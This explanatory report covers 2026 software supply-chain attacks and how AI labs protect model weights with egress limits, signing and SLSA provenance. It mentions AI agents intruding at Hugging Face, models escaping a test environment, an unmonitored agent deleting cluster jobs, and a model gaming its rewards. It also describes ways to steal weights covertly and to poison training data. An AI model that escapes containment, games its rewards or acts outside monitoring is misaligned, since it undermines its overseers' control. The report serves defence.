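LiteLLM's release controls slowed the attacker down. The attacker first proposed a change that would make the release system fetch the package from a malicious repository, but strict approval rules blocked it. The attacker then used the owner's token to turn off the rules and make the change, which was more likely to attract attention.

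A release normally needed one engineer to start it and a special account, tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, to approve it. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to release fixes faster, so one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could also have used the owner's token to remove the device requirement, so the attack might have succeeded even under the old rule. But the attacker would have had to make one more conspicuous change.

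Version 1.107.0 was released at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM acknowledges in *17 posts tagged with "incident-report"* (2026) that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the release, so a user who checked the signature would presumably have found it valid. The official container images, which had been safe in March, were malicious this time. In Microsoft's analysis, *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) found the same general approach as in March, with code that ran when Python started and stole credentials.

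The LiteLLM team learned of the problem shortly before 13:00 UTC, which was 6 a.m. in California. PyPI stopped offering the version at 13:23. The container images stayed up until 14:20 because the team had to wake the people with access to their registry.

The changes that LiteLLM announced in March dealt mainly with what a malicious dependency could do inside its build. The October attacker didn't need a malicious dependency, because they had the owner's power to change the rules of the build. LiteLLM's users, however, faced the same threat both times, a trusted package that had become malicious.

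### Downloads and victims

Wiz estimated that the malicious package was downloaded about 49,000 times, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026), an article on the news site The Record. The number of victims could be much smaller. CI/CD systems often start each job on a fresh machine and download every package again, so one company may account for hundreds of downloads. Security companies and registry mirrors also fetch new releases automatically. Some copies never run, or run on machines that hold no valuable secrets.

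A download count can also understate the number of victims. If a developer builds the package into a container image, one download may put the malware on hundreds of servers. A count of PyPI downloads would also leave out anyone who got the malware through LiteLLM's own malicious container images.

Some of the thefts clearly succeeded. About four and a half hours after the release, Wiz saw the attacker trying stolen AWS credentials to find out which AI models each account could use. Criminals do this to run expensive models and leave the account's owner with the bill, known as "LLMjacking". By 26 October no organization had publicly confirmed a breach through version 1.107.0. That is only weak evidence that little happened, since a company may not know its keys were copied or may prefer not to announce it.

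### How long a stolen secret stays useful

PyPI removed the malicious versions within 40 minutes in March and within two hours in October. Quick removal prevents new infections, but secrets that attackers have already copied still work until they expire or their owner revokes them.

Owners can take a long time to disable stolen keys. In August, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some of the keys stolen in March and found that they still worked, according to TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data*. The organization had insisted that it had rotated them, but it may have created new keys without disabling the old ones. SOCRadar also found a seller on Telegram offering more than 150 GB of data from the campaign, so people other than the original thieves may now be trying the keys.

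Incomplete revocation also made both LiteLLM compromises possible. Aqua replaced only some of its credentials, which left TeamPCP a way into Trivy, and LiteLLM's forgotten master key gave access to its GitHub organization. Each company knew about the exposure and had begun to respond, but it was difficult to find and disable every secret the attacker might have reached before the attacker could use one to obtain more. After October, LiteLLM stopped trying to separate exposed tokens from safe ones and began revoking every token on all its internal systems and vendor platforms.

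In November the company also began signing its releases without a stored signing key, so there is no long-lived key for an attacker to copy. This alone would not have stopped the October release, because the attacker used LiteLLM's own pipeline to sign it.

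## Could a compromised dependency steal or alter model weights?

As of early December 2026, no AI developer appears to have publicly confirmed that anyone stole or altered a frontier model's weights through a build dependency. The closest known cases involve other assets. The attackers who reached Mistral advertised source code. According to VentureBeat, the four terabytes reportedly taken from Mercor included references to Meta's training methods, but the reported contents did not include weights.

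A break-in at Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models, came closer to the weights. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how, in July, an intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on the company's servers, collected cloud credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, and it checked its container images and published packages and found them clean. The intruder was a system of AI agents, and OpenAI later disclosed that its own models had escaped from a sealed test environment during an evaluation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) treats the two events as one incident.

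The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that nothing has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a lab may never notice the theft unless its logs recorded the transfer or the thief uses the model openly. Labs' records also have gaps. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, describes an AI agent that deleted many jobs on an Anthropic cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic's monitoring of AI use did not cover that agent, and staff found out only because the jobs were gone, whereas copying a weight file would have left nothing missing.

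### Three places where packages run

A lab's dependencies run on its build systems, training clusters and inference servers, and the risk to the weights is very different in each.

A build system normally holds no weights, because compiling and packaging software doesn't require them. Malicious code there can reach the weights only indirectly, by stealing credentials for the lab's weight storage or by changing software that the lab will later run on machines that hold the weights.

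Research on PyTorch, the open-source framework that many developers use to train and run models, showed how serious the second route could be. SecurityWeek's *New Class of CI/CD Attacks Could Have Led to PyTorch Supply Chain* reports the work of John Stawinski, a researcher at the security company Praetorian. PyTorch used self-hosted runners for some automated jobs, and Stawinski found that an outsider could run code on them without anyone's approval. This was a research finding, not a criminal attack, but Techzine's *Critical supply chain attack possible via PyTorch* lists what an attacker could have done next, including publishing malicious PyTorch releases and adding code to the project's main branch. Although PyTorch's build machines held nobody's weights, a malicious release from them could have run alongside the weights of every lab that installed it.

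A malicious dependency could do the most lasting damage in the training cluster, the large group of machines that work together on one model, because later versions of the model would inherit any change to the weights. The training program changes the weights at every step and regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy from which it can resume after a failure. It therefore needs permission to read and write the weights, and every package it loads gets the same permission.

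Attackers have already got malicious code into training software. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to PyPI. PyTorch's nightly builds (test versions published every day) depended on a package with the same name in the project's own registry. The installer gave PyPI precedence, so people who installed a nightly build on Linux between 25 and 30 December got the malicious package instead. The stable releases were not affected.

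PyTorch (2022) found that the malicious program ran when other code imported the package, which PyTorch did not do by default. It collected environment variables, where developers often keep passwords, along with SSH keys (used to log in to other machines) and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory. It skipped files of 99,999 bytes or more, so any normal weight file was far too large, and it could take at most about 100 MB of files from each machine, apart from the SSH keys. But the attacker chose that size limit, and the program ran on machines people used for AI work, with the permissions of whoever had started it.

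PyTorch replaced the dependency with pytorch-triton and registered a harmless package under that name on PyPI so that nobody else could claim it.

A similar compromise in April 2026 affected PyTorch Lightning, a popular framework for organizing training code. In an advisory included in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), the developer said that versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 contained code that appeared to harvest credentials. The developer told users to replace all their keys and tokens and rebuild affected systems from a clean state. As with torchtriton, the attackers seem to have wanted secrets they could use elsewhere.

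An inference server loads a finished model and uses it to answer requests. A company can encrypt the weights in storage, but the server has to decrypt them to use them, so they stay in memory in usable form for as long as it runs. Any package in the same process can access that memory. Very large models are usually split across several chips or machines, so one process may hold only part of the weights, but it can often read the rest from the storage where it got its own part.

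A malicious dependency in a desktop app is much further from the weights. Even with a stolen credential, it would have to find a server that accepts the credential and get past any network restrictions, and the account would need permission to read the files. Each step can fail or set off an alarm. A malicious package in the inference server can already read the weights, so the main remaining obstacle is getting the data out.

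A compromised package can affect inference software that doesn't use it. *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)* (Neely, 2026) cites an analysis by the security company SafeDep, which found that October's malicious LiteLLM release ran in any Python process on the machine, even one that never used LiteLLM. Many inference servers, including vLLM, are Python programs, so installing that release on the same machine for an unrelated purpose could have exposed them.

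Stolen weights also come without some of the developer's safeguards. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, according to ai.rud.is. Fable 5, the public version, runs with a broader set of classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests. A thief who copied Fable 5's weights would in effect have Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to invited users because of its hacking ability.

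### How long the weights take to leave

Model weights are unusually large for valuable secrets, so a lab can help protect them by limiting how much data may leave the machines that hold them (an egress limit). *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, however they broke in. The defence therefore doesn't depend on knowing which package is malicious.

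The time it takes to steal a file is its size in bits divided by the rate at which data can leave. For example, one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 in NVIDIA's model catalogue takes up 131.43 GB, or about 1.05 trillion bits. Copying it out would take 17.5 minutes at a limit of one gigabit per second, and just over 12 days at one megabit per second. These limits are illustrations, not any lab's real settings. The table compares these times with those for smaller things an attacker might want.

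| What leaves | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 weights | 131.43 GB | 17.5 minutes | 12.2 days |
| Source code archive (the size advertised in the Mistral case) | 5 GB | 40 seconds | 11 hours |
| Home directory files (the most torchtriton could take) | 100 MB | 0.8 seconds | 13 minutes |
| Private signing key | about 2 KB | almost instant | 0.016 seconds |

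These are minimum times, since the thief would have to share the connection with legitimate traffic. A larger model would take proportionally longer. But *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) argues that thieves could shrink the weights before sending them, so a lab that bases its limit on the original file size will overestimate its protection.

The twelve days needed to copy the Llama file help only if the lab notices the theft in that time. After attackers stole the European Commission's cloud keys through Trivy in March, its monitoring took five days to raise an alert. At one megabit per second, a thief could copy 54 GB in five days, about 41% of the Llama file, which would probably not be enough to run the model. But LiteLLM's exposed master key was not revoked for four and a half months, long enough to copy the whole file several times.

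Anthropic introduced egress limits in May 2025, together with its Claude Opus 4 model. *Activating ASL3 protections* calls them "preliminary" and describes two ways they help. Unusual bandwidth use can reveal a theft in progress, and security systems can then block the traffic. Over time, Anthropic also expects to make the limits so low that copying the weights out unnoticed would be very difficult, even for someone who had otherwise "significantly compromised" its systems. Setting up the limits also forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

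*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for the highest level of protection on RAND's scale, recommends enforcing the bandwidth limit in hardware. Malware that has taken over a server may be able to change the server's settings but cannot speed up a physically slow connection.

### The cost of a tight limit

The same connection has to carry the model's answers to users, so a busy service needs a lot of capacity. If a model writes 100 tokens (short chunks of text) per second for each user, at about four bytes per token, each user needs 3,200 bits per second. A one-megabit connection could then serve about 300 people at once. Serving 100,000 people would take 320 megabits per second, which is enough to send out the Llama file in 55 minutes.

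Tight limits are therefore easiest to apply on training clusters and on servers for models that few people use. A public service can spread its users over many clusters and set a lower limit on each, but it must then protect a copy of the weights on every cluster.

Several proposals would reduce the amount of legitimate data that has to leave the protected area. The SL5 standard suggests moving systems that need a lot of data inside it and removing the model's reasoning from responses before sending them out. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* points out that ordinary language compresses much better than weights generally do, so a lab could compress its answers and lower the limit on outgoing data. More radically, it proposes letting the most capable model answer only short questions from a weaker model, which would then write the full response for the user. This might suit a lab's most dangerous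 models, but users would get text written by the weaker model.

A patient thief could also stay under the limit by mixing stolen data with normal traffic. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* notes that the load on inference servers varies so much that it could hide a thief's activity. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a more specific check, in which the lab verifies that the responses leaving a server are ones the model would have produced, to catch someone hiding pieces of the weights in what look like ordinary answers. The paper also recommends that every message leaving the server match an incoming request, so that malicious code could not start sending data by itself.

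### What egress limits leave exposed

Even under the lower limit in the table, an attacker could copy out a signing key in a fraction of a second. Most of the malicious packages in the 2026 attacks collected small secrets, such as API keys and cloud credentials. Attackers can use these to steal much more data from other systems. For example, they used keys stolen through Trivy to take 340 GB of data from the European Commission. An egress limit that covers only the machines holding the weights would not stop that kind of theft.

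A small secret can also defeat the limit indirectly. If a stolen credential opens a second copy of the weights, perhaps in a backup or on another cloud provider's storage, the thief can take that copy instead, so the limit has to apply everywhere the lab keeps its weights. This may be why Anthropic's list of weight protections, as ai.rud.is summarizes it, also includes restrictions on cloud storage locations and a rule that privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Anthropic removed its caveats about six of the ten controls from the public version of the list, so outsiders cannot judge how complete those six are.

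Egress limits also do little against distillation, in which someone trains another model on the first one's answers, because the transcripts needed are tiny compared with the weights. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic considers about 10,000 transcripts enough for a successful attack, provided that they really improve the other model.

### Allowlists, approvals and encrypted memory

Labs use other controls to stop malicious code from running or from reaching the weights in the first place.

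Binary allowlisting lets a machine run only approved programs. It might have stopped torchtriton, which hid its malicious code in a separate program. It is less effective against a malicious package written in Python, because the program that runs is Python, which the lab has already approved. The lab would also have to approve each version of each package to close this gap.

An allowlist can also cover network destinations. By August 2026, Anthropic had set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Malware on such a cluster can't contact its owner unless it finds a destination the lab has allowed. The block also has to cover domain name lookups, the requests that computers make to find a website's address. Many networks let these through without much scrutiny, and Torchtriton sent its data out in encrypted lookups.

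Two-party authorization requires a second person to approve access to the weights. This protects against a dishonest employee or a single stolen account. It fails if the attacker controls both accounts, as LiteLLM's attacker did in October. It also doesn't stop a malicious package in an inference server, because the server already has permission to use the weights. Anthropic has separately reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access, which leaves fewer credentials worth stealing.

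Confidential computing addresses a different threat, an attacker who controls the rest of the machine but not the program using the weights, such as a cloud administrator or malware in another program. Some recent processors and AI chips can encrypt a program's memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so this attacker sees only encrypted data. When the program starts, the hardware hashes the loaded code and signs the result. A separate key server releases the key for decrypting the weights only if the hash matches an approved value.

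This would help against a malicious package elsewhere on the server. In the October LiteLLM case, for example, Python processes outside the protected area could not have read the weights inside it. It would not help if the lab had unknowingly built a malicious package into the inference program, because that package would be part of the approved code. The hash would match, and the hardware would protect the malware along with the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* calls hardware-level protection promising but adds that not all inference servers have it.

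### How developers sign weights

An attacker can alter a model without sending anything out, so egress limits offer no protection. Google (2025) describes attacks that range from small adjustments of the weights to hidden behaviours that appear only in response to particular inputs. Some weight file formats can also carry program code that runs when someone loads the model, so a file in one of these formats can act much like a malicious package.

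Attackers have many opportunities to tamper with a model because it passes between several teams. One team trains the original model, a second may adapt it to a particular task, and a third builds it into a product. Between these stages, the files often sit on a model hub, which is a site or internal store for sharing models.

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation, is designed to reveal changes made to a model on its way to users. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that OMS treats a model as a set of files. The set includes the weights, which are often split into several parts, and may also include configuration files and the tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers the model processes.

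The signing program hashes each file and lists the hashes in a manifest. It then signs the manifest and saves the signature in a separate file, so the model itself does not change. To check the model, a user's program verifies the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest. If an attacker has changed even one number in a weight file, that file's hash will no longer match. Because a single signature covers the whole manifest, an attacker also can't combine genuine weights with a genuine tokenizer from a different version.

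Developers can sign with a conventional private key, but OpenSSF recommends Sigstore, a free service that removes the need to keep one. The developer or automated job proves its identity by logging in, then Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate and records each signature in a public log. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) advises developers to watch this log for signatures they did not make, which would suggest that someone else was using their identity.

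The signing tool is itself a Python package, and it requires eight others. A lab that runs it at the end of training therefore adds dependencies to a machine that can change the weights and sign them. NVIDIA tells its users to check the tool's hash when they install it.

### Who signs models

NVIDIA was the first major model hub to offer signed models. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says it has signed everything it publishes in its catalogue since March 2025, a month before the first stable version of the signing tool came out. *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* (Crouse, 2025) reports that IBM released its Granite 4.0 models with signatures that October. IBM's *Signature verification* still describes the feature as experimental.

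OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype at Kaggle, Google's site for data scientists, that automatically signed models when people uploaded them. It used the uploader's Kaggle identity and showed other users whether the signature was valid. This is convenient, but it protects a model only after upload. If malware on the uploader's computer had already changed the weights, Kaggle would have signed the changed version.

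Signatures are useful only if someone checks them. Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's AI working group and works on security at OpenAI, said in a July interview, *Signing the Future* (OpenSSF, 2026), that frameworks such as PyTorch might in future refuse to load a model whose signature is invalid. Until they do, people who download models must check signatures themselves or trust the hub to do it.

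Users of ChatGPT or Claude never receive the weights, so they can't check a signature on them. But inside a lab, signing could confirm that the weights on an inference server are the ones that left the training cluster. This would stop an attacker who could write to the stored files but could not sign new ones, if the server checked the signature every time it loaded the model.

### Why a signature cannot show that training was clean

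A signature covers the weights as they were when the developer signed them. If a malicious package altered the model during training, the signing program would hash and sign the altered weights, and every later signature check would succeed. Google acknowledges that signing protects users "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised".

Maruseac said that nobody can tell from the weights alone whether a model is malicious, and that the harm shows only when someone runs it. Testing helps, but a hidden behaviour may depend on an input that the testers never try.

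Sabotage during training has happened, though apparently not through a dependency. Maruseac mentioned cases in which interns damaged a checkpoint belonging to other interns. The training job restarted from the damaged copy, and the finished model was less accurate. Signing each checkpoint and verifying it before a restart would have exposed the damage, because it happened between two steps of the training. It would not expose changes a malicious framework made while the training program was running.

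An attacker could also alter the training data instead of the weights. A draft that Sharif submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force cites 2025 research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise language models of every size tested. A compromised package that prepares the data could add that many, and the signature on the finished model would still be valid.

OpenSSF is working on records that would link each model to the datasets and earlier models it was made from. These would be particularly useful after an incident. For example, when PyTorch Lightning's developers announced the compromise in April, a lab with complete records of the software used in each run could have looked up which models it had trained with version 2.6.2 or 2.6.3. The records would not have shown whether the malicious code had changed those models, but the lab would have known which ones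 to investigate or retrain.

### How far a training run can be repeated

Retraining a model is a clear test for tampering only if repeated runs without tampering produce exactly the same weights. A developer who trains a small model on a single machine, with the same software, data and random starting values, can often get identical weights by choosing settings that fix the order of every calculation. These settings usually slow training, and the weights may still differ on another type of chip or with a newer version of the framework.

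The order of additions matters because computers round each result. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result, 100.4, to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but they also perform huge numbers of additions in parallel, and the order can depend on which part of the chip finishes first. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so tiny differences can grow.

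Large runs add other sources of variation. Replacing failed machines can change how the work is divided. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts at tasks, so one different word early in an attempt can lead to different training data from then on. A full repeat would also cost about as much as the original run.

Repeating only part of the training, starting from a saved checkpoint, takes less compute than repeating all of it. Labs already restart from checkpoints for other reasons. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview after the model began gaming its rewards, and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the problem appeared. The company changed the training tasks before continuing, so the restart did not test whether training is repeatable. But a lab that discovered a malicious package in its training software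 could recover in the same way, if it knew when the package had arrived and still had a checkpoint from before then.

To detect tampering, the lab would have to compare the repeated section of training with the original. Unless the two runs match exactly, the lab must decide how much difference to accept as rounding, and an attacker could try to keep the changes within that margin. The lab would also need a clean copy of the software for the second run, because if both runs loaded the same malicious framework, they could produce the same altered weights and the lab would see no difference.

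## What does a SLSA level guarantee?

A signature shows who released a file but very little about how they made it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is meant to address this by defining evidence of how a file was built, which other people can check. An artifact is any file that a build produces, such as an app, a package or a container image.

The current version, 1.2, has separate tracks for builds and for source code, each with its own levels.

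### The Build Track

The Build Track is about provenance, a record of which platform built an artifact, from which source and with which settings. An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact, such as its provenance.

SLSA divides a build platform such as GitHub Actions into two parts. The control plane belongs to the platform's operator and starts each build. The build environment is the runner, which the project's steps and their dependencies control. The levels depend largely on how well the platform separates the two.

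At Level 1, provenance exists but may be unsigned. It helps to catch mistakes, such as a release built from a commit that isn't in the official repository, but SLSA calls it "trivial to bypass or forge". At Level 2, the build runs on a hosted platform, which generates and signs the provenance. The signature reveals tampering after the build. Forging the provenance takes a deliberate attack, though SLSA says this may be easy.

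Level 3 is meant to prevent tampering during the build. The platform must stop builds from influencing one another and prevent the project's build steps from accessing the key that signs the provenance. SLSA recommends this level for most software releases, although existing platforms usually need significant changes to reach it.

Level 3 is the highest level of SLSA's Build Track. An early draft had a fourth level that required hermetic builds, which can use only inputs declared in advance, and a future version may restore some of that level's requirements. A Level 3 build can still download anything from the internet. The guarantee is only that "a well-intentioned build runs securely", and it doesn't cover a malicious employee of the build platform.

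### The Source Track

Version 1.2 added the Source Track, which covers how code gets into a repository. Level 1 requires a version control system. At Level 2, the system preserves the full history of each branch and issues a record of who made each change, when, and under which rules. At Level 3, the system also continuously enforces the rules the organization chose for its important branches. At Level 4, two trusted people must review every change.

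The rules count only while they are in force. If someone turns off a rule, changes made while it is off break its continuity, and the organization has to establish continuity again from a later change. In October, the LiteLLM attacker used the owner's token to turn off the approval rules. The Source Track could not have prevented that, but if the repository had been at Level 4, its records should have shown the lapse, and anyone who required Level 4 could have refused the release.

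### A simplified provenance record

Suppose the AI developer in the earlier example builds its desktop chat app on GitHub's hosted runners. A shortened version of the provenance might look like this:

| Field | Example value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| subject | chat-app-2.4, hash 9f3c… | Identifies the exact file |
| predicateType | SLSA provenance, version 1 | Gives the format of the record |
| buildType | GitHub Actions workflow | Explains how to interpret the parameters |
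| externalParameters | Repository example-lab/chat-app, branch main, workflow "release" | Lists what the platform received as instructions |
| resolvedDependencies | Commit 4b7e… of the repository | Lists inputs that the build fetched |
| builder.id | GitHub-hosted runner | Identifies the platform that ran the build |

The app's npm packages could also appear under resolvedDependencies, but SLSA requires only a best effort to list them, even at Level 3.

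No field contains the SLSA level. That comes from whoever checks the record.

### How a consumer checks the record

A company that wants to check the app before installing it starts with a list of the build platforms it trusts and the highest SLSA level it trusts each one to meet. It verifies the signature on the record, computes the app's hash and compares it with the hash in the record's subject field. It then looks up the builder in its list to find the level. Two companies can assign different levels to the same file because their lists can differ. SLSA gives the example of a builder whose identifier contains "l3" but which a verifier trusts only to Level 2.

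Next, the company compares the record with what it expects for this app: the official repository, the usual build type and the usual parameters. Without this step, an attacker could copy the code to another repository, add malware and build it on GitHub, and the signature would still be valid and the builder correct. SLSA also advises verifiers to reject any parameter they don't recognize.

The company can use expectations that the producer publishes, or it can accept the first version it sees and investigate when a later one differs. In the Go programming language, a package's name is the address of its source repository, so the name itself provides the main expectation. A registry can also check a package when the producer uploads it, which SLSA recommends because it protects everyone who downloads the package.

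### Why a level does not cover dependencies

SLSA rates each artifact separately, so an app can be at Build Level 3 even if every package inside it is at Level 0. For a developer with hundreds or thousands of transitive dependencies, this is SLSA's most important limit. If the app's build installs a malicious package in the normal way, the provenance will still correctly show that the expected platform built the expected source.

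SLSA Level 3 does not require a project's dependencies to be at Level 3, for a practical reason. If it did, a project would have to wait for its dependencies, which would have to wait for theirs, and so on back to the start of the supply chain. SLSA argues that this would force people to start with the least risky components and would block progress everywhere else. The 2026 attacks make the point about risk less convincing, since several began well upstream of the eventual victims, but a level that almost nobody could reach would not have protected those victims either.

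A consumer can instead apply SLSA recursively, checking the provenance of each dependency and of its own dependencies in turn. This requires a complete list of inputs, provenance for each, and expectations for each package. The consumer must also decide where to stop, because the compiler that built a package was built by another compiler, and so on. To save work, a trusted party can check an artifact once and issue a signed summary of the result, called a Verification Summary Attestation.

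Recursive checks would help against some attacks. SLSA cites event-stream, where an attacker published a malicious version of a dependency that didn't match its source code. A check might also have caught the malicious Axios releases, which were published from a stolen account.

### Draft tracks for dependencies and build environments

As of December 2026, SLSA's *Dependency Track* is still a working draft that its editors may change or discard. It states that recursive verification "is not achievable across most of the open-source ecosystem", because most projects don't publish the necessary attestations. Under the draft, the organization that downloads a package therefore produces its own record of how it brought the package in.

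At Level 1 ("Inventoried"), the organization has such a record for every dependency. At Level 2 ("Controlled"), it configures its builds to get all packages, including transitive ones, through one platform that checks their hashes and signs the records. Level 3 ("Screened") requires that builds cannot get packages any other way, and that a package's code cannot reach the platform's signing key or interfere with other packages.

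The draft is inconsistent about what else Level 3 requires. Its table of levels includes a malware check and a minimum age for new versions, but its notes say it does not prescribe particular policies. This matters because a minimum age would have kept the malicious Axios version out of OpenAI's signing job, whereas a signed record of its arrival would not. The draft also leaves out developer tooling, so it may do little to protect employees' laptops.

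SLSA's *Build Environment track*, also a draft, covers the machine that runs the build. Level 1 requires signed provenance for the machine's image, the template the platform uses to create the machine. Level 2 adds evidence that the machine started from the expected image, and Level 3 adds evidence from the hardware, to protect against an attacker who controls the cloud provider's host software. But the track "assumes full trust" in the software that comes with the image or that the build installs later, so even Level 3 of this track would not address a malicious npm package that the build installs.

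### Trusted publishing

With trusted publishing, which npm and PyPI both support, a project doesn't need to store a publishing token that attackers could steal. Its maintainers tell the registry which CI/CD workflow may release the package. When that workflow runs, it obtains a short-lived OIDC token and uses it instead of a password to prove its identity to the registry.

Provenance can link the published package to its source. GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) explains why npm did not simply ask maintainers to sign packages with their own keys. Attackers can steal a key, and a maintainer's signature doesn't show which source code went into the package. npm wanted people to trust the source code and the build process instead.

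*Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (Adventures in Nodeland, 2026) describes the goal as proof of "who published the package and with what workflow". Nine days after the newsletter appeared, malicious TanStack packages came with accurate proof of both.

### How attackers used TanStack's own release job

TanStack published its account on the day of the attack, 11 May 2026, and traeai's *Postmortem* has the full text. That morning, an outsider proposed a change to TanStack's code on GitHub. An automated workflow built the proposed code to measure its effect on package size. The workflow used the pull_request_target trigger, so it ran with the project's own privileges and didn't wait for a maintainer to approve a newcomer's code.

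The workflow's author had seen the danger and tried to limit this job to read-only permissions. But those permissions didn't apply to the cache, a store of downloaded packages that jobs reuse to save time. The outsider's code put malicious files in the cache, which TanStack's release job also used.

Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted two unrelated changes, and each started the release job. The job loaded the contaminated cache and ran the attacker's code. Because the job was allowed to publish packages, it could obtain an OIDC token. The attacker's code took the token from the runner's memory and used it to publish to npm directly. It released 84 malicious versions of 42 packages between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC. These infected machines at OpenAI and Mistral, among others.

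The attack needed all three weaknesses (the privileged trigger, the shared cache and the exposed token), and TanStack notes that none would have been enough alone. The attacker did not steal an npm password or edit the release workflow. The workflow skipped its own publishing step because the malicious code had made the tests fail.

An outside researcher reported the attack at about 19:50. TanStack had no alerts for unexpected releases. It couldn't remove most of the packages, because npm doesn't let publishers remove a package that others depend on. TanStack marked the affected versions as deprecated and asked npm to take them down.

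TanStack then removed the risky trigger, turned off its caches and pinned all its GitHub Actions to exact commits, as heise's *After cyberattacks* reports. GitHub changed its defaults the following month. On 18 June, GitHub (2026) made its standard action for downloading a repository's code refuse this use of pull_request_target unless a project opts out. On 26 June, GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced that workflows outsiders can start could no longer write to the main branch's shared cache. This second change closes the path from the pull request to the release job, even for projects that don't use SLSA.

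### Level 2 or Level 3?

According to several reports, the malicious packages had valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations. If so, the highest level of the Build Track failed against a fairly ordinary attack.

SLSA's maintainers replied that the attestations were valid but that the platform behind them did not meet Level 3. npm's built-in provenance reaches Level 2, because a hosted platform runs the build and consumers can authenticate the record. Level 2 does not require isolation between builds. The maintainers list three Level 3 requirements that the attack violated:

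- One build must not be able to put false entries into a cache that another build uses.
- A build must not have access to the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance.
- One build must not be able to persist into, or influence, the environment of a later build.

TanStack's size-measuring job contaminated the release job's cache, which broke the first and third rules. The release job then exposed the identity that npm's provenance relies on for signing, which broke the second rule.

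The maintainers are right that a valid signature on a provenance record can't establish Level 3, which by definition depends on an assessment of the platform. They are also right that a platform with properly isolated caches would have blocked this route. The attacker's code would have stayed in the job that measured package sizes, which had no permission to publish.

The reply is less reassuring about the stolen token, which let the attacker both obtain a certificate for signing provenance and upload packages to npm. Level 3 protects the platform's signing secrets, but the right to publish a package belongs to the project. A platform could satisfy the rule about secrets and still run the build in a job that is allowed to publish. Malicious code in that job might be unable to forge Level 3 provenance, but it could upload a package without any. The protection against forgery would then help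 only if npm or the user refused packages without provenance.

### What Level 3 still cannot see

Suppose the attacker had instead compromised one of TanStack's build tools and published a malicious version of it on npm. The release job would have downloaded the tool as usual, without any tampering with the cache or interference from another build. A Level 3 platform would have recorded the build correctly and signed the provenance, but the resulting packages could still have been malicious.

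Reaching SLSA Level 3 would not, by itself, have protected the Apple signing certificate in OpenAI's signing job in March. The job itself installed Axios, so isolating it from other builds would have made no difference. The certificate was also OpenAI's secret, not the build platform's, and Level 3 has no rule against giving such a secret to a job that also runs dependencies.

The Eclipse Foundation's *Don't become the next Trivy* similarly warns that if a release workflow has weak settings, the attestation "just faithfully records a compromised build". *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, a 2026 conference talk, lists forged artifacts and unexpected build environments among the problems that SLSA catches well, and suspicious dependencies among those it only helps people investigate.

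Level 3 also assumes that the attacker can't change the source. On 1 June, three weeks after the TanStack attack, someone compromised a GitHub account and used it to make Red Hat's own pipeline build malicious npm packages. *OIDC Provenance Didn't Save TanStack or Red Hat*, a post on the vendor blog getcommit.dev, reports that there were 32 packages and that they too had valid attestations. The attacker used commits that didn't belong to any of the project's branches. A consumer who required Source Track evidence, which covers only changes that went through a protected branch, might have rejected the packages, but better isolation between builds would not have helped.

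A project at Level 3 still has to trust someone. On GitHub, projects currently reach Level 3 by calling a shared release workflow that other people maintain, so their own developers can't alter the steps that produce the provenance. Fewer people could then forge the provenance, but SLSA's maintainers acknowledge that "the trust root moves rather than disappears". Whoever controls the shared workflow could compromise every project that uses it.

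Shared workflows also make checking a little harder. *A Difference Without a Distinction* explains that the signing certificate then identifies the repository that holds the shared workflow, while a separate field gives the project's source repository. A consumer who checked only the workflow's repository would accept packages from any project that uses the same workflow.

### Which checks would have raised an alarm?

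TanStack's malicious packages would have passed a check for the expected builder and source. Their attestations correctly listed GitHub's hosted runner as the builder, TanStack's router project as the repository, and the usual release workflow on the main branch. The attacker had used the real pipeline, so stricter rules about the same fields would not have changed the result.

The status of the two release runs was more revealing, because both runs failed and yet npm received new packages from both. Standard SLSA tools don't check whether a run failed, but SLSA's maintainers say that an alert for packages published during failed runs would have detected the attack within minutes. The first run ended eight seconds after its packages began to appear on npm, and the second batch followed about five and a half minutes later, so an automatic response might have prevented the second batch.

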